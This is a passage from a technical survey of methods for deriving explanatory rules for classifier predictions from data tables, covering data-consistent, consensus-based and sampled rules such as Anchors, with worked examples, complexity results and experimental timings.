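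The general guarantee for this greedy method is that its rule has at most 1 + ln n times as many conditions as the smallest possible rule, where n is the number of rows to hit. (Rudin and Shaposhnik give the logarithm of the number of features instead, which is not a valid bound in general.) With 10,000 rows the factor is about ten, so if the smallest rule has three conditions, the guarantee limits the greedy rule to about thirty.

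### Why a smallest rule is harder to find

Finding a smallest rule means ruling out every smaller set of features. With 250 features, there are about 2.6 million sets of three features and 320 billion sets of six.

Rudin and Shaposhnik proved that finding a smallest data-consistent rule is NP-hard by showing that it includes the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Suppose a broadcaster wants to reach every town in a region with as few radio masts as possible, and each possible mast reaches certain towns. Let each mast be a feature and each town a recorded instance with the other prediction. The instance differs from the explained one in exactly those features whose masts reach the town. A data-consistent rule with k conditions then corresponds to k masts that together reach every town, so a fast method for finding smallest rules would also solve the broadcaster's problem.

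Marques-Silva and colleagues gave essentially the same proof in 2025. They wrote that Rudin and Shaposhnik had not analyzed the problem's complexity, but the 2019 version of Rudin and Shaposhnik's work contains the proof above. Marques-Silva and colleagues also showed that deciding whether a rule with at most k conditions exists is NP-complete, since checking a proposed rule against the table takes polynomial time. This makes the problem easier than its counterpart for neural networks, where checking even a single rule can be intractable.

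In practice, solvers often find smallest rules quickly. Rudin and Shaposhnik tested their programs on FICO's data about 9,871 applications for home equity credit, with 23 features and predictions from eight kinds of classifier. After they converted the features to binary ones, finding a smallest rule typically took less than 15 seconds. The rules had fewer than three conditions on average, and 90% had four or fewer. The experiment produced 394,940 rules and took about two weeks on three machines.

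### Rules that cover more of the table

Two rules of the same minimum size can differ greatly in support, the number of recorded observations that satisfy them. Rudin and Shaposhnik therefore give a second program that also counts the covered observations with the same prediction as the explained instance. Each observation i with that prediction has a variable r_i, which may be 1 only if the rule covers the observation. To enforce this, the number of features in the rule on which observation i differs from the explained instance must be at most M(1 − r_i), where M is the total number of features. This number must therefore be 0 when r_i is 1, and the constraint has no effect when r_i is 0.

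In the example, row 9 is the instance being explained. Row 7 differs from it only in B, and row 8 differs from it in C and D. Every data-consistent rule includes C, so none covers row 8. The rule {A, C, D} covers rows 7 and 9, but {A, B, C, E} covers only row 9.

The program maximizes a weighted difference between support and length. If each observation adds 1 to the score and each condition subtracts 10, a longer rule scores higher only if it covers more than ten extra observations for each extra condition. On the FICO data, Rudin and Shaposhnik could raise the average support by roughly 300 observations with an average of one added condition.

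For continuous features, the algorithm first finds several smallest rules whose thresholds are the explained instance's own values. In an additional step, it widens these thresholds one recorded value at a time, as long as the rule stays data-consistent, and returns the widened rule with the largest support. This resembles the widening procedures for globally consistent rules, but each check uses the table instead of a solver.

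Rules from the continuous version had an average of 2.14 conditions and a support of 1,020 observations, and each took less than 30 seconds to compute. Rules from the binary version had an average support of 778, and the program that maximizes their support needed a time limit of 60 seconds. Rudin and Shaposhnik conclude that it is better to avoid converting continuous features to binary ones when possible. Support varied widely in both versions. For one rule in ten, it was at most 29 observations with continuous features and at most 17 with binary ones.

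*Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) proposes allowing exceptions to a rule in order to increase its support. A rule is q-consistent if at least a share q of the observations it covers get the explained prediction. In the A-to-E table, {A, E} covers rows 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9, three of which have prediction 1. This rule is q-consistent for q = 60%, and it has two conditions and a support of five instead of three conditions and a support of two.

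The relaxed problem is harder to solve. The original program requires the rule to exclude every observation with the other prediction, while the relaxed one has to track which of those observations the rule covers. Even the original support program can be slow. In a reproduction for the 2023 paper, the solver SCIP took 101 seconds to find the best solution.

Cooper and Amgoud take coverage into account without allowing exceptions. They consider coverage because features often depend on each other. Suppose a classifier gives a positive prediction for anyone who is a woman or pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "is a woman" and "is pregnant" are both irreducible rules, but the second is redundant because it covers only some of the people the first covers. They therefore accept a rule only if no other data-consistent rule covers all the same recorded instances and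 at least one more.

On the A-to-E table, this requirement eliminates {A, B, C, E}, since {A, C, D} covers row 9 and also row 7. One way to find such a rule is to try adding recorded instances to the coverage:

1. Start with {A, B, C, E}, which covers only row 9.
2. Try to add row 7. Rows 7 and 9 agree on A, C, D and E, and these four features form a data-consistent rule, so it replaces the first one.
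3. Try to add row 8. Rows 7, 8 and 9 agree only on A and E, and {A, E} has exceptions, so row 8 stays out.
4. Remove redundant conditions. E is redundant, which leaves {A, C, D}.

Cooper and Amgoud proved that finding a rule of this kind takes O(m²n²) time. The rule may not have the largest support in the table, because another rule could cover a larger but different group of instances.

### CovAXp

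Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues designed CovAXp to find short irreducible rules without solving the full optimization problem. Like the greedy approximation, it gives priority to features that hit many rows, but it checks for redundancy each time it adds a feature.

It ranks the features by weight. A feature's weight is the number of rows of the difference matrix that it hits, plus the share of the instances with the explained prediction that have the same value for that feature as the explained instance. This share is at most 1, so it mostly breaks ties, in favour of features whose conditions cover more of those instances.

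| Feature | Rows hit | Agreement in rows 7 to 9 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 of 3 | 3.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 of 3 | 2.67 |
| C | 1 | 2 of 3 | 1.67 |
| D | 3 | 2 of 3 | 3.67 |
| E | 3 | 3 of 3 | 4.00 |

CovAXp builds a rule one feature at a time and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. It adds a feature only if the feature passes three checks:

- The feature hits at least one row that the rule does not yet hit.
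- Every feature already in the rule still has a row that it alone hits.
- The features not yet tried can still hit all the remaining rows.

The second check guarantees that the finished rule is irreducible. If each feature in the rule is the only one to hit some row, dropping any one leaves a row unhit.

On the A-to-E table, the search starts with E, which has the highest weight, and then adds D. {A, E} is now the only row that E hits and D does not. Adding A would leave E without a row of its own, so A fails the second check. Every rule must contain A, so this branch cannot succeed. The search adds C, runs out of candidates, and returns to the stage where the rule contained only E. It then adds A. D now fails the second check, because A and D together hit every row that E hits. The search must add B to hit the row {B, D}, and it ends with {A, B, C, E}.

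Because CovAXp preferred E, it found a rule with four conditions, although one with three exists. If it had started with D, it would have found {A, C, D}. Without the second part of the weight, D and E would have been tied. In the 2026 comparison on 35 datasets, though, CovAXp's rules were on average only slightly longer than the smallest ones.

Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues describe CovAXp's running time as polynomial, but they bound only the cost of each step and the depth of the search. Because the search can backtrack, the running time also depends on the number of branches explored, and they prove no polynomial bound on that number. They rely instead on the observation that the three checks eliminate most branches in practice.

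CovAXp can compute a shorter rule that fails to exclude some counterfactuals. The user sets a target for the true negative rate, which is the share of recorded counterfactuals that the rule excludes. In the example, {A, D} excludes every counterfactual except row 3, so its true negative rate is five out of six, or 83%. Its precision is only two out of three, or 67%, because it covers rows 3, 7 and 9, and row 3 is an exception. When counterfactuals greatly outnumber the instances that a rule covers correctly, the rule can have a true negative rate close to 100% and still have low precision.

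### How many rules a table allows

A table can have at most n minimal rows, since each comes from a recorded instance. It can have far more irreducible rules. To show this, Marques-Silva and colleagues group the features into pairs and give each pair one row, in which only those two features differ from the explained instance. With six features, the matrix is:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
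| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An irreducible rule must include exactly one feature from each pair. Three pairs allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules, and m features allow 2^(m/2). A table with 250 features and only 125 rows has about 4 × 10^37 irreducible rules, all of which are also smallest rules.

Listing every rule is therefore sometimes impossible, but the minimal rows still show which features belong to at least one irreducible rule (all five in the A-to-E table) and which belong to every rule (A and C). One pass through the matrix finds the features that belong to every rule, since each is the only differing feature in some row. Finding the minimal rows takes longer, O(mn²) time, because it means comparing every pair of rows.

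A solver can produce several rules, from shortest to longest. After finding each rule, the program adds a constraint that prevents later rules from containing all of that rule's features. In the example, the first solution is {A, C, D}. Every rule must include A and C, so the new constraint b_A + b_C + b_D ≤ 2 excludes D, and the next solution is {A, B, C, E}. After the program adds a constraint for that rule too, no solution remains, which proves that the list is complete.

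Solvers that start from a model instead of a table do not have the counterfactuals in advance, so they usually have to search for rules and minimal changes at the same time. Marques-Silva and colleagues note that a solver with a table can avoid this by first computing all of the table's minimal changes in polynomial time.

### Running times on large tables

Marques-Silva and colleagues timed their algorithms on 30 datasets with 10 to 250 features and between 1,000 and more than a million rows. They explained ten random instances from each dataset on a computer with 16 GB of memory and averaged the times. The table shows the longest time for each task.

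| Task | Longest time |
|---|---|
| find one minimal row | 16.3 seconds |
| find all minimal rows | 31,176 seconds |
| find one irreducible rule | 71.3 seconds |
| find one smallest rule | 66.8 seconds |
| list 10,000 rules | 139.2 seconds |
| find which features are in some rule or in every rule | 1.12 seconds |

Finding all the minimal rows took by far the longest. It took over 250 seconds on only seven of the 30 datasets, but more than eight and a half hours on one of them. The number of rows affects the running time most because the algorithm compares rows in pairs, and a million rows form about 500 billion pairs.

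The times for rules don't include finding the minimal rows, because Marques-Silva and colleagues started each task from those rows and timed that step separately. Finding a smallest rule from a large table may therefore take much longer than 67 seconds, unless the solver works on the full matrix. FastAXp can also run on the full matrix, in O(mn) time, but the experiment did not time it that way.

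Finding a smallest rule took about as long as finding any irreducible one, even though only the first problem is NP-hard. Marques-Silva and colleagues had first made that problem easier for the solver by removing trivial cases from the matrix. The similar running times suggest that real tables seldom resemble the hard cases in the NP-hardness proof.

The experiment measured only time, so it does not show whether the rules were useful. The datasets included real-valued features, and the algorithms compared values by strict equality, which can produce short rules that cover almost nobody, as with the debt of exactly 10,000.37. The researchers also explained the classes recorded in existing datasets instead of a model's predictions, although the algorithms treat both the same way.

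### Older forms of the computation

Besides rough set theory, Marques-Silva and colleagues name the logical analysis of data, which dates from 1988, and testor theory as older fields with equivalent methods for computing minimal rows. As far as they know, their algorithms for finding one irreducible or one smallest rule are new.

A testor is a set of features that is enough to tell apart instances of different classes, and it is irreducible (or "typical") if no feature can be dropped. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues note that an irreducible data-consistent rule corresponds to an irreducible testor. CovAXp adapts an algorithm for finding testors by adding a check and a greedy ordering of the features.

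The methods differ mainly in which instances they compare. A testor for the whole A-to-E table must distinguish each of the three instances with prediction 1 from each of the six with prediction 0, which takes 18 comparisons instead of six. The minimal rows of the larger matrix are {A}, {C} and {D}, so the only irreducible testor is {A, C, D}. An explanation of a single instance can use fewer features. For example, "B = 0 and D = 1" is a data-consistent rule for row 7.

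Work on testors also offers ways to compare values besides checking whether they are strictly equal. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues think these could be used to extend table-based explanations to more complex features.

### Rules for a chosen set of instances

A user may want a rule that holds for only part of a table, such as applicants from the past year or customers of one branch. *Relative Keys* (An and Cao, 2024) bases such rules on relative keys. A relative key is a set of features whose values determine the prediction within a chosen set of instances, called the context. The term comes from databases, where a key is a set of columns whose values identify a row.

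The choice of context can change which rules are valid. If the context for the A-to-E example leaves out row 5, the minimal rows are {A}, {C} and {D, E}, and the irreducible rules are {A, C, D} and {A, C, E}. The second rule is not data-consistent for the full table because it covers row 5. A smaller context can only make it easier to find a short rule, so readers need to know which instances the rule is about.

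An and Cao's program, CCE, computes relative keys without access to the model. Finding the shortest key is again NP-complete, so they developed faster algorithms with guarantees on how well a key agrees with the predictions in its context. In tests on nine datasets with seven explainers, these algorithms were about a hundred times faster.

Some of the algorithms process a whole context at once, and others work online, as new instances arrive. Suppose a program has returned {A, C, E} and row 5 then enters the context. This adds the row {B, D} to the difference matrix. The rule contains neither feature, so the program has to add B or D. Adding B gives the irreducible rule {A, B, C, E}. Adding D makes {A, C, D} enough, but a program that only adds features would keep the redundant E.

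## When does a rule that fits the recorded data hold for new inputs?

A single new row can refute a data-consistent rule, because the rule usually covers inputs that nobody has recorded, and the classifier may give one of them a different prediction. A recorded counterfactual remains a counterfactual as the table grows, because the classifier's different prediction for that input is already known.

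The list of seven inputs that Marques-Silva and colleagues took from their function with sixteen inputs illustrates the difference:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 |
| 0010 | 0 |
| 0011 | 0 |
| 0110 | 0 |
| 1000 | 1 |
| 1100 | 1 |
| 1111 | 1 |

The instance to explain is again 1111. The minimal changes in this table are {1, 2} and {1, 4}, so the irreducible data-consistent rules are {1} and {2, 4}. Rule {1} fails on the unlisted input 1011, but {2, 4} holds for all sixteen inputs.

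The seven rows give no reason to prefer the true rule, {2, 4}, over the false rule, {1}. The false rule is shorter and has more support, because three recorded inputs satisfy it and only 1111 itself satisfies the true rule.

All the counterfactuals from the seven rows remain valid, although some are no longer minimal. For example, changing features 1 and 2 still turns the output to 0, but the new row 1011 shows that changing feature 2 alone is enough.

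Adding rows to the data can remove rules from the set of data-consistent rules but never add any. That set always contains every globally consistent rule, so the problem is to identify which of its rules are globally consistent.

### Coherence and monotonicity

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, studied which properties a program that computes rules from a table can have. Two of them concern new inputs:

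- Coherence means that rules for different predictions never apply to the same input.
- Monotonicity means that a rule stays valid when the table grows.

Ordinary data-consistent rules satisfy neither monotonicity nor coherence. The rule {1} breaks monotonicity because the row 1011 is a counterexample to it. Coherence also fails. For the instance 0000 in the seven-row table, "feature 1 is 0" is a data-consistent rule for output 0, because all four recorded inputs with feature 1 equal to 0 have that output. But {2, 4} is a data-consistent rule for output 1, and the unrecorded input 0101 satisfies both rules.

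The classifier can give 0101 only one output, so at least one of the rules must be false. Running the classifier on 0101 outputs 1, which refutes the rule for 0000.

Coherent rules can still be false. The rules "if feature 1 is 1, the output is 1" and "if feature 1 is 0, the output is 0" can never apply to the same input, but the full table contains counterexamples to both.

Amgoud and colleagues proved that a program cannot combine coherence with irreducible rules if it has to explain every instance. Their proof uses a table with two binary features and three classes:

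| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 0 | B |
| 0 | 0 | C |

The only irreducible rule for the row with class A is "feature 2 is 1", and the only one for class B is "feature 1 is 1". An input with both features equal to 1 satisfies both rules. A similar example shows that monotonicity is also incompatible with irreducible rules. Amgoud and colleagues recommend giving up irreducibility, because they consider a rule with unnecessary conditions better than an erroneous one and because legislators increasingly require an explanation for every decision.

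### Three kinds of coherent rule

The simplest coherent program returns the whole instance as its rule. This is also monotonic, but it tells the user nothing.

Amgoud and colleagues propose two alternatives. One keeps only irrefutable rules, meaning data-consistent rules that do not clash with any data-consistent rule for a different prediction. There can be exponentially many opposing rules, but to test a candidate, a program needs to check only one rule for each recorded instance with a different prediction. This is the longest rule for that instance that could still apply to the same input as the candidate. If this rule has exceptions in the table, so does every shorter version of it. The test therefore takes polynomial time, and a program can find an irrefutable rule by deleting conditions one at a time.

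On the seven-row table, neither {1} nor {2, 4} is irrefutable. The rule {2, 4} is true, but it is eliminated because it conflicts with the false rule "feature 1 is 0". The shortest irrefutable rule for 1111 is {1, 2, 4}, which is true but has a redundant condition.

Irrefutable rules can be much longer on real data. Amgoud and colleagues used the zoo dataset, which describes 101 animals by 16 features and sorts them into seven classes. "Gives milk" is a data-consistent rule for classifying an antelope as a mammal, and "has feathers" is one for classifying a crow as a bird. The two rules would assign different classes to an animal with both features, although the dataset contains no such animal. The irrefutable rule that Amgoud and colleagues found for the antelope has 14 conditions, including that it is not venomous and has four legs.

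Irrefutable rules are not monotonic either. Adding a row can introduce a data-consistent rule that conflicts with an old rule. The old rule then stops being irrefutable, even if the new row is not an exception to it.

The other alternative is to train a surrogate, a simpler classifier that agrees with every recorded prediction, and compute rules that are globally consistent for the surrogate. A decision tree can serve as the surrogate because it can fit any table that has no contradictory rows, and its rules are easy to check. The rules are coherent because they all describe the same function. The surrogate rule is "gives milk" for the antelope and "has feathers and does not give milk" for the crow.

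However, the rules depend on the surrogate's predictions for unrecorded inputs, which can be wrong. Marques-Silva and colleagues trained a decision tree on the seven-row table with standard software. The tree tests only feature 1, so its only irreducible rule for 1111 is {1}, and the method returns this false rule. It also rejects the true rule {2, 4}, because the tree's output for 0101 is 0.

Amgoud and colleagues also proved that for any coherent set of rules that explains every recorded instance, some function fits the data and makes all the rules true. Such rules could therefore be right, but they are certain to be right only if they are true for every function that fits the data.

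### Consensus-based rules

*Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* (Mencía, Béjar and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which rules that fit the recorded data also hold for new inputs. In one example with three binary features, the table lists six of the eight possible inputs. The output is 0 for 000, 001, 011 and 100, and 1 for 101 and 110.

Each recorded input gives a rule with three conditions that covers only that input. The inputs 000 and 001 have the same output and differ only in feature 3, which is always 0 or 1. Feature 3 therefore makes no difference when features 1 and 2 are both 0, so a rule with just those two conditions is valid.

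This step is an instance of the consensus operation from propositional logic. The operation takes one valid rule for each possible value of a feature, all with the same prediction, drops the conditions on that feature, and combines the remaining conditions into a new rule. If these conditions do not contradict each other, the new rule is valid, because any input that satisfies it has some value for the dropped feature and so satisfies one of the original rules. A consensus-based rule is one that repeated use of this operation can produce from the recorded inputs.

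Mencía and colleagues prove in two parts that only these rules are certain. They first show that a rule is consensus-based exactly when every input it covers is in the table with the explained prediction. The operation never adds an unrecorded input, since every input the new rule covers was already covered by one of the old rules. Conversely, if all the inputs a rule covers are in the table, the operation can merge them into the rule one feature at a time.

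Suppose a rule covers an unrecorded input. Some function fits the whole table but gives that input a different prediction from the rule's, so the rule is not true for every function that fits the table. If the classifier's prediction for that input also differs from the rule's, recording it refutes the rule. Consensus-based rules are therefore the only monotonic rules and the only ones that must be globally consistent.

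Without assumptions about the classifier, a rule computed from a table of recorded data is certain to hold only if it covers no inputs outside the table.

The result also makes consensus-based rules easy to check by counting. A program counts the recorded instances that satisfy the rule and have the explained prediction, then checks whether the total equals the number of inputs the rule covers. The number of covered inputs is the product of the domain sizes of the features the rule leaves free. The test assumes that the table has no duplicate rows and that each feature has finitely many values. It takes O(nm) time for n rows and m features.

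To list all the consensus-based rules for an instance, a program goes through the recorded instances with the same prediction. For each, it tests the rule made up of the features on which the two instances agree. For the input 000 in the example, the steps are:

| Recorded input with output 0 | Features shared with 000 | Inputs covered | Of these, recorded with output 0 | Consensus-based? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
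| 000 | {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 001 | {1, 2} | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 011 | {1} | 4 | 3 | no |
| 100 | {2, 3} | 2 | 2 | yes |

The rule {1} is data-consistent, but it also covers the unrecorded input 010.

This procedure finds every consensus-based rule. Each such rule covers some input that differs from the explained instance in every free feature. That input must be in the table, and the program derives the rule from it. There are therefore at most n such rules, and testing n candidates takes O(n²m) time. Picking the smallest rule from the list adds little time, whereas finding a smallest data-consistent rule is NP-hard.

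### The price in length

Mencía and colleagues computed these rules for three standard datasets, treating the recorded classes as predictions. They removed duplicate rows from the zoo dataset. The kr-vs-kp dataset lists chess positions and whether a player can win from each one, and the car dataset contains a rating for every possible combination of six features.

| | zoo | kr-vs-kp | car |
|---|---|---|---|
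| Features | 16 | 36 | 6 |
| Rows | 59 | 3,196 | 1,728 |
| Average length of the smallest rule | 14.98 | 33.68 | 2.10 |
| Shortest rule for any instance | 14 | 31 | 1 |
| Average number of rules per instance | 3.03 | 11.86 | 24.12 |
| Average seconds per instance | 0.0005 | 2.13 | 0.22 |

The rules for zoo and kr-vs-kp are too long for most readers and cover very few inputs. A kr-vs-kp rule that fixes 34 of the 36 features applies to four combinations of values. The rules for car are short because its table is complete, which also makes them the same as the globally consistent rules.

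Adding data shortens consensus-based rules only slowly. A rule that leaves f binary features free covers 2^f inputs, and the table must contain all of them. With a million rows, a rule can leave at most 19 features free, so a consensus-based rule for the chess data would still need at least 17 conditions.

Mencía and colleagues also tracked rule length as a table grew from 5% of all possible inputs to 100%. For two functions with 64 inputs each, the average length fell fairly steadily. For car, most of the fall came as the table neared 100%. They suggest that choosing new inputs close to the explained instance would shorten the rules sooner than adding inputs at random.

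They propose using the same reasoning to check shorter rules, not replacing those rules with these longer ones. If changing only one feature alters the prediction, every globally consistent rule must include that feature. When the classifier is available, testing a feature takes at most one call for each of its other values. For the instance 1111, four calls are enough to test all four features. The results show that every valid rule must include feature 2, so the rule {1} is invalid, even though it looked well supported in the seven-row table.

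A table can sometimes provide the same information without a classifier. For 32% of the chess positions, the table was enough to prove that at least one feature was necessary, and for 94% it was enough to prove that at least one was unnecessary.

### Learning a rule with a bounded error

*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, by Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), describes a method that keeps rules short by not requiring them to hold for every new input. The method treats finding a rule as a machine-learning problem. It assumes that the recorded inputs are random samples from some distribution and judges a rule by how often it will be wrong on further samples from that distribution.

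A rule's precision error is the share of the inputs it covers that get a prediction other than the explained one, or 100% minus its precision. Its loss is the share of all inputs it gets wrong when used as a two-class classifier, which predicts the explained class for inputs that satisfy the rule and the other class for the rest. A rule that misses many inputs with the explained prediction can therefore have a high loss.

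The method looks for a rule with at most k conditions that has the lowest loss on the samples. With m binary features, there are about m^k such rules at most. This number is small enough for a moderate sample to estimate the loss of all of them accurately at the same time. The required number of samples is

n ≥ (2/ε²) × (k ln m + ln(2/δ)).

With at least this many samples, the theorem of Koriche and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

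average precision error ≤ lowest possible loss + ε.

The average is over instances drawn from the distribution, and the lowest possible loss is the loss of the best rule with at most k conditions. For 60 features, five conditions, a margin ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 4,800 samples. With 1,000 samples, the margin grows to about 0.22.

Koriche and colleagues point out that the bound may fail for an individual instance. Suppose a rule covers 2% of inputs and half of these are exceptions. The exceptions add only one percentage point to the loss, but the rule's precision error is 50%.

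Even for the average, the bound is too strong as stated. Suppose that 10% of inputs belong to class A and the rest to class B, and that the classes are so evenly mixed that any five conditions leave these proportions unchanged. Rules for A then have a precision error of 90% and rules for B have one of 10%, so the average over all instances is 18%. The best rule for B has a loss of only 10%. A five-condition rule for A covers one input in 32 and has a loss of only 12.5%, mostly because it correctly predicts B for nearly all other inputs. With enough samples, the theorem would therefore imply that the average precision error is at most 12.5% plus a tiny margin, which is less than the actual 18%.

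The proof averages over instances as if they all shared one rule, and it assumes that this rule agrees with the classifier on each of them. But a shared rule disagrees with the classifier on a fraction of instances equal to its loss. Including these disagreements doubles the loss term in the bound.

### The constraint program and its results

Finding the rule with the lowest loss is NP-hard, so Koriche and colleagues use a constraint solver. One variable per feature records whether the rule includes that feature, and one per sample records whether the rule gets that sample wrong. A sample with the explained prediction counts as an error if the rule does not cover it, and a sample with the other prediction counts as an error if the rule covers it. The solver minimizes the number of errors, subject to the limit on conditions. The integer program of Rudin and Shaposhnik instead forbids exceptions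 and minimizes the number of conditions.

A faster version counts only the exceptions and ignores samples that the rule fails to cover. It no longer minimizes the loss, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The researchers tested both versions on neural networks for 25 datasets, explaining 100 instances from each. They used 1,000 samples, at most five conditions and a limit of 60 seconds per rule. The table gives averages over the datasets for both versions and for Anchors.

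| Method | Average precision error |
|---|---|
| Full constraint program | 18% |
| Faster version | 22% |
| Anchors | 51% |

The full program had a lower error than Anchors on every dataset, and the faster version did on all but one. The full program's error ranged from 2% on the iris flower data to 66% on the tumour data, where five conditions were apparently too few to approximate the network. Even with a good average error of 18%, almost one in five of the covered inputs gets a different prediction.

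The full program averaged about 60 seconds on 16 of the datasets, so it usually ran out of time and returned the best rule it had found so far, but the theorem requires the best rule overall. The faster version averaged between 0.03 and 36 seconds, and Anchors took less than one second.

Koriche and colleagues note that Anchors sometimes returned a rule for a prediction other than the one they wanted to explain, which their own programs cannot do. This accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

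Random samples can also be unrealistic. Koriche and colleagues divided each numerical feature into three ranges, turned these into binary features, and measured the errors on uniformly random combinations. The iris data has four measurements, which give 12 binary features if each range has its own. Only 81 of the 4,096 combinations place every measurement in exactly one range. The other 98% describe flowers that cannot exist, so the measured error is weak evidence of the error on real flowers.

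### Inputs that cannot occur

Global consistency has the same problem more severely, because a single impossible input can disqualify a rule. The classifier's predictions for such inputs may also be arbitrary, since its training data contained nothing like them. Someone who only wants to know how the bank treats real applicants could reasonably reject this standard.

One response is to state which inputs are possible and require the rule to hold only for those. Cooper and Amgoud call a restriction such as "men cannot be pregnant" an integrity constraint. Suppose the bank in the earlier example accepts applications only from people aged 50 or under. The approved 51-year-old is then no longer a possible input, so the refused customer's rule doesn't need its age condition. It becomes "accounts at least 4 and income at most 500", which still holds for everyone who can apply.

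Constraints can only make rules shorter in this way. Every irreducible rule remains valid when some inputs become impossible, though some of its conditions may become redundant. The shorter rule is guaranteed to hold only while the constraint does. If the bank raises its age limit, the customer's shorter rule becomes false even though the classifier has not changed.

Under constraints, an irreducible rule can also include a condition on a feature that the classifier does not use, whereas without constraints every condition concerns a feature that affects the prediction. Suppose an insurer's classifier refuses anyone without a driving licence and uses no other feature. If nobody under 17 can hold a licence, "age at most 15" is a valid irreducible rule for a refused 15-year-old. The usual proof that the classifier depends on age fails here because it would need a 15-year-old with a licence.

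There can be very many such rules. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the classifier uses only the last of n binary features, but a constraint makes that feature equal 1 exactly when about half or more of the other features equal 1. With 21 features, the instance whose features all equal 1 has 184,757 irreducible rules, and only one of them includes the feature the classifier uses.

Cooper and Amgoud remove these extra rules by applying the coverage test they use for tables to every possible input. In the example with 21 features, only the rule about the last feature remains. For a classifier whose structure is known, checking whether a rule passes this test is Π₂ᵖ-complete, a higher complexity class than that of checking whether the rule is valid.

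Cooper and Amgoud also observe that a data-consistent rule is a globally consistent one under an artificial constraint, namely that only the recorded inputs can occur. The standards therefore differ in what they assume about the domain:

| The rule must hold for | Assumption |
|---|---|
| every combination of values | any combination may occur |
| combinations that satisfy stated constraints | the constraints exclude no real input |
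| combinations in which linked features match a recorded row | no other combinations of the linked features occur |
| recorded instances only | no other inputs matter |

GeCo can apply the third standard to groups of features, such as postcode and city, to keep unrealistic people out of the search. This plausibility constraint is reasonable for postcode and city if the table is large, but less so for age and income, where a combination missing from the table may just be rare.

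Other plausibility constraints describe what one customer can change, for example that her age can only rise. These constraints are suitable for giving advice but not for checking a rule, because they would hide exceptions among younger applicants.

A mistaken constraint can hide a real exception. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that identifies mammals. It classifies a mouse as a mammal, explained by the rule "milks its young", and an eagle as a non-mammal, explained by the rule "lays eggs". The platypus does both, so one of the rules must be false. But someone who had never heard of a platypus might have added the constraint that no animal does both, and the two rules would then have passed every check.

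Cooper and Amgoud hope to learn constraints from the data, limiting each to a few features to keep the task manageable. Deciding whether an absent combination of feature values is impossible or just rare would still require judgement about the domain, because the table looks the same in both cases.

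## How do sampling-based explainers find rules?

Anchors tests a rule by running the classifier on random inputs that satisfy it. The rule passes if nearly all of them get the same prediction as the input being explained. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) presented the method in *Anchors* as a way to explain any classifier, including those for text and images. In one of their examples, a model predicts which loans on the website Lending Club will turn out bad, and the rule for one prediction is that the borrower's FICO credit score is at most 649.

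### The definition of an anchor

The method needs a perturbation distribution D, which describes random variations on the explained instance. An anchor is a rule that is true of the explained instance and whose precision under D is at least τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. The exact precision is too costly to compute for a black box, so they require only that

P(precision ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If τ is 0.95, up to 5% of the inputs that a rule covers may be exceptions. If δ is 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that unrepresentative samples make a rule with more exceptions than that look good enough. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, instead uses δ for the allowed share of exceptions and leaves out the confidence level.

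If several rules qualify, Anchors chooses the one with the highest coverage under D. By default, the released code for text instead looks for the shortest rule, because short rules tend to cover more and computing coverage can be slow (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022, *A Sea of Words*).

### Where the samples come from

To test a rule on tabular data, Anchors keeps the rule's conditions fixed and takes all the other features together from one row of a validation dataset. Some real person therefore had that combination of other features, but it may not fit the fixed conditions. For example, if a rule fixes the age at 20, the row may supply thirty years of credit history.

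Anchors takes the rest of the row as a whole from one person in the data, which also limits the exceptions its samples can include. The rule "age at most 50, exactly four accounts" is false because the bank approves an applicant who meets both conditions and has an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000. Anchors can test this applicant only if someone in the data has both that income and that debt, whereas GeCo can take the income from one person and the debt from another.

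For text, the conditions require certain words to be present. The 2018 paper replaces the other words with similar ones of the same part of speech. A sentiment model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is {not, bad}, because the model also rates nearly all the variations that keep these two words as positive. For images, Anchors keeps some regions and superimposes another picture on the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting images are unrealistic but found them revealing. An image classifier still recognized a beagle when it appeared to be underwater or to have a human body.

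### How the search builds a rule

Anchors starts with the empty rule and adds one condition at a time. The simplest version keeps only the extension with the highest estimated precision in each round, so it can never undo a poor choice. The full version is a beam search, which keeps the best 10 rules:

1. Extend each kept rule with every condition it lacks, and discard any extension whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far.
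2. Estimate the precision of the extensions by sampling, and keep the 10 that appear most precise.
3. If the lower confidence bound on a kept rule's precision exceeds τ, the rule is an anchor. Record it if its coverage is the highest so far.
4. Repeat until no extensions remain.

Discarding rules in step 1 is safe because adding a condition can never raise coverage.

Step 2 determines most of the computation required. Some candidates are clearly poor after a few samples, while others are hard to tell apart. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is a machine. Playing it means drawing an input that satisfies the rule and running the classifier on it. The reward is 1 if the classifier returns the prediction being explained and 0 otherwise. They choose which machine to play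 next using KL-LUCB, an algorithm for finding the best subset of machines. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013) analyzed this algorithm in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*.

### One round with numbers

Suppose the simple version of the search has reached the rule "income at most 500" for the refused customer, and only three conditions can be added: "accounts at least 4", "age at most 50" and "debt at least 10,000". Among applicants with such an income, the bank refuses exactly those aged 50 or under with at least four accounts. If 60% of applicants are 50 or under, half have at least four accounts, and the features are independent, then adding each condition on its own gives a true precision of 60%, 50% and 30%, respectively. Anchors has to estimate these precisions.

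After 100 samples per candidate, the results might be:

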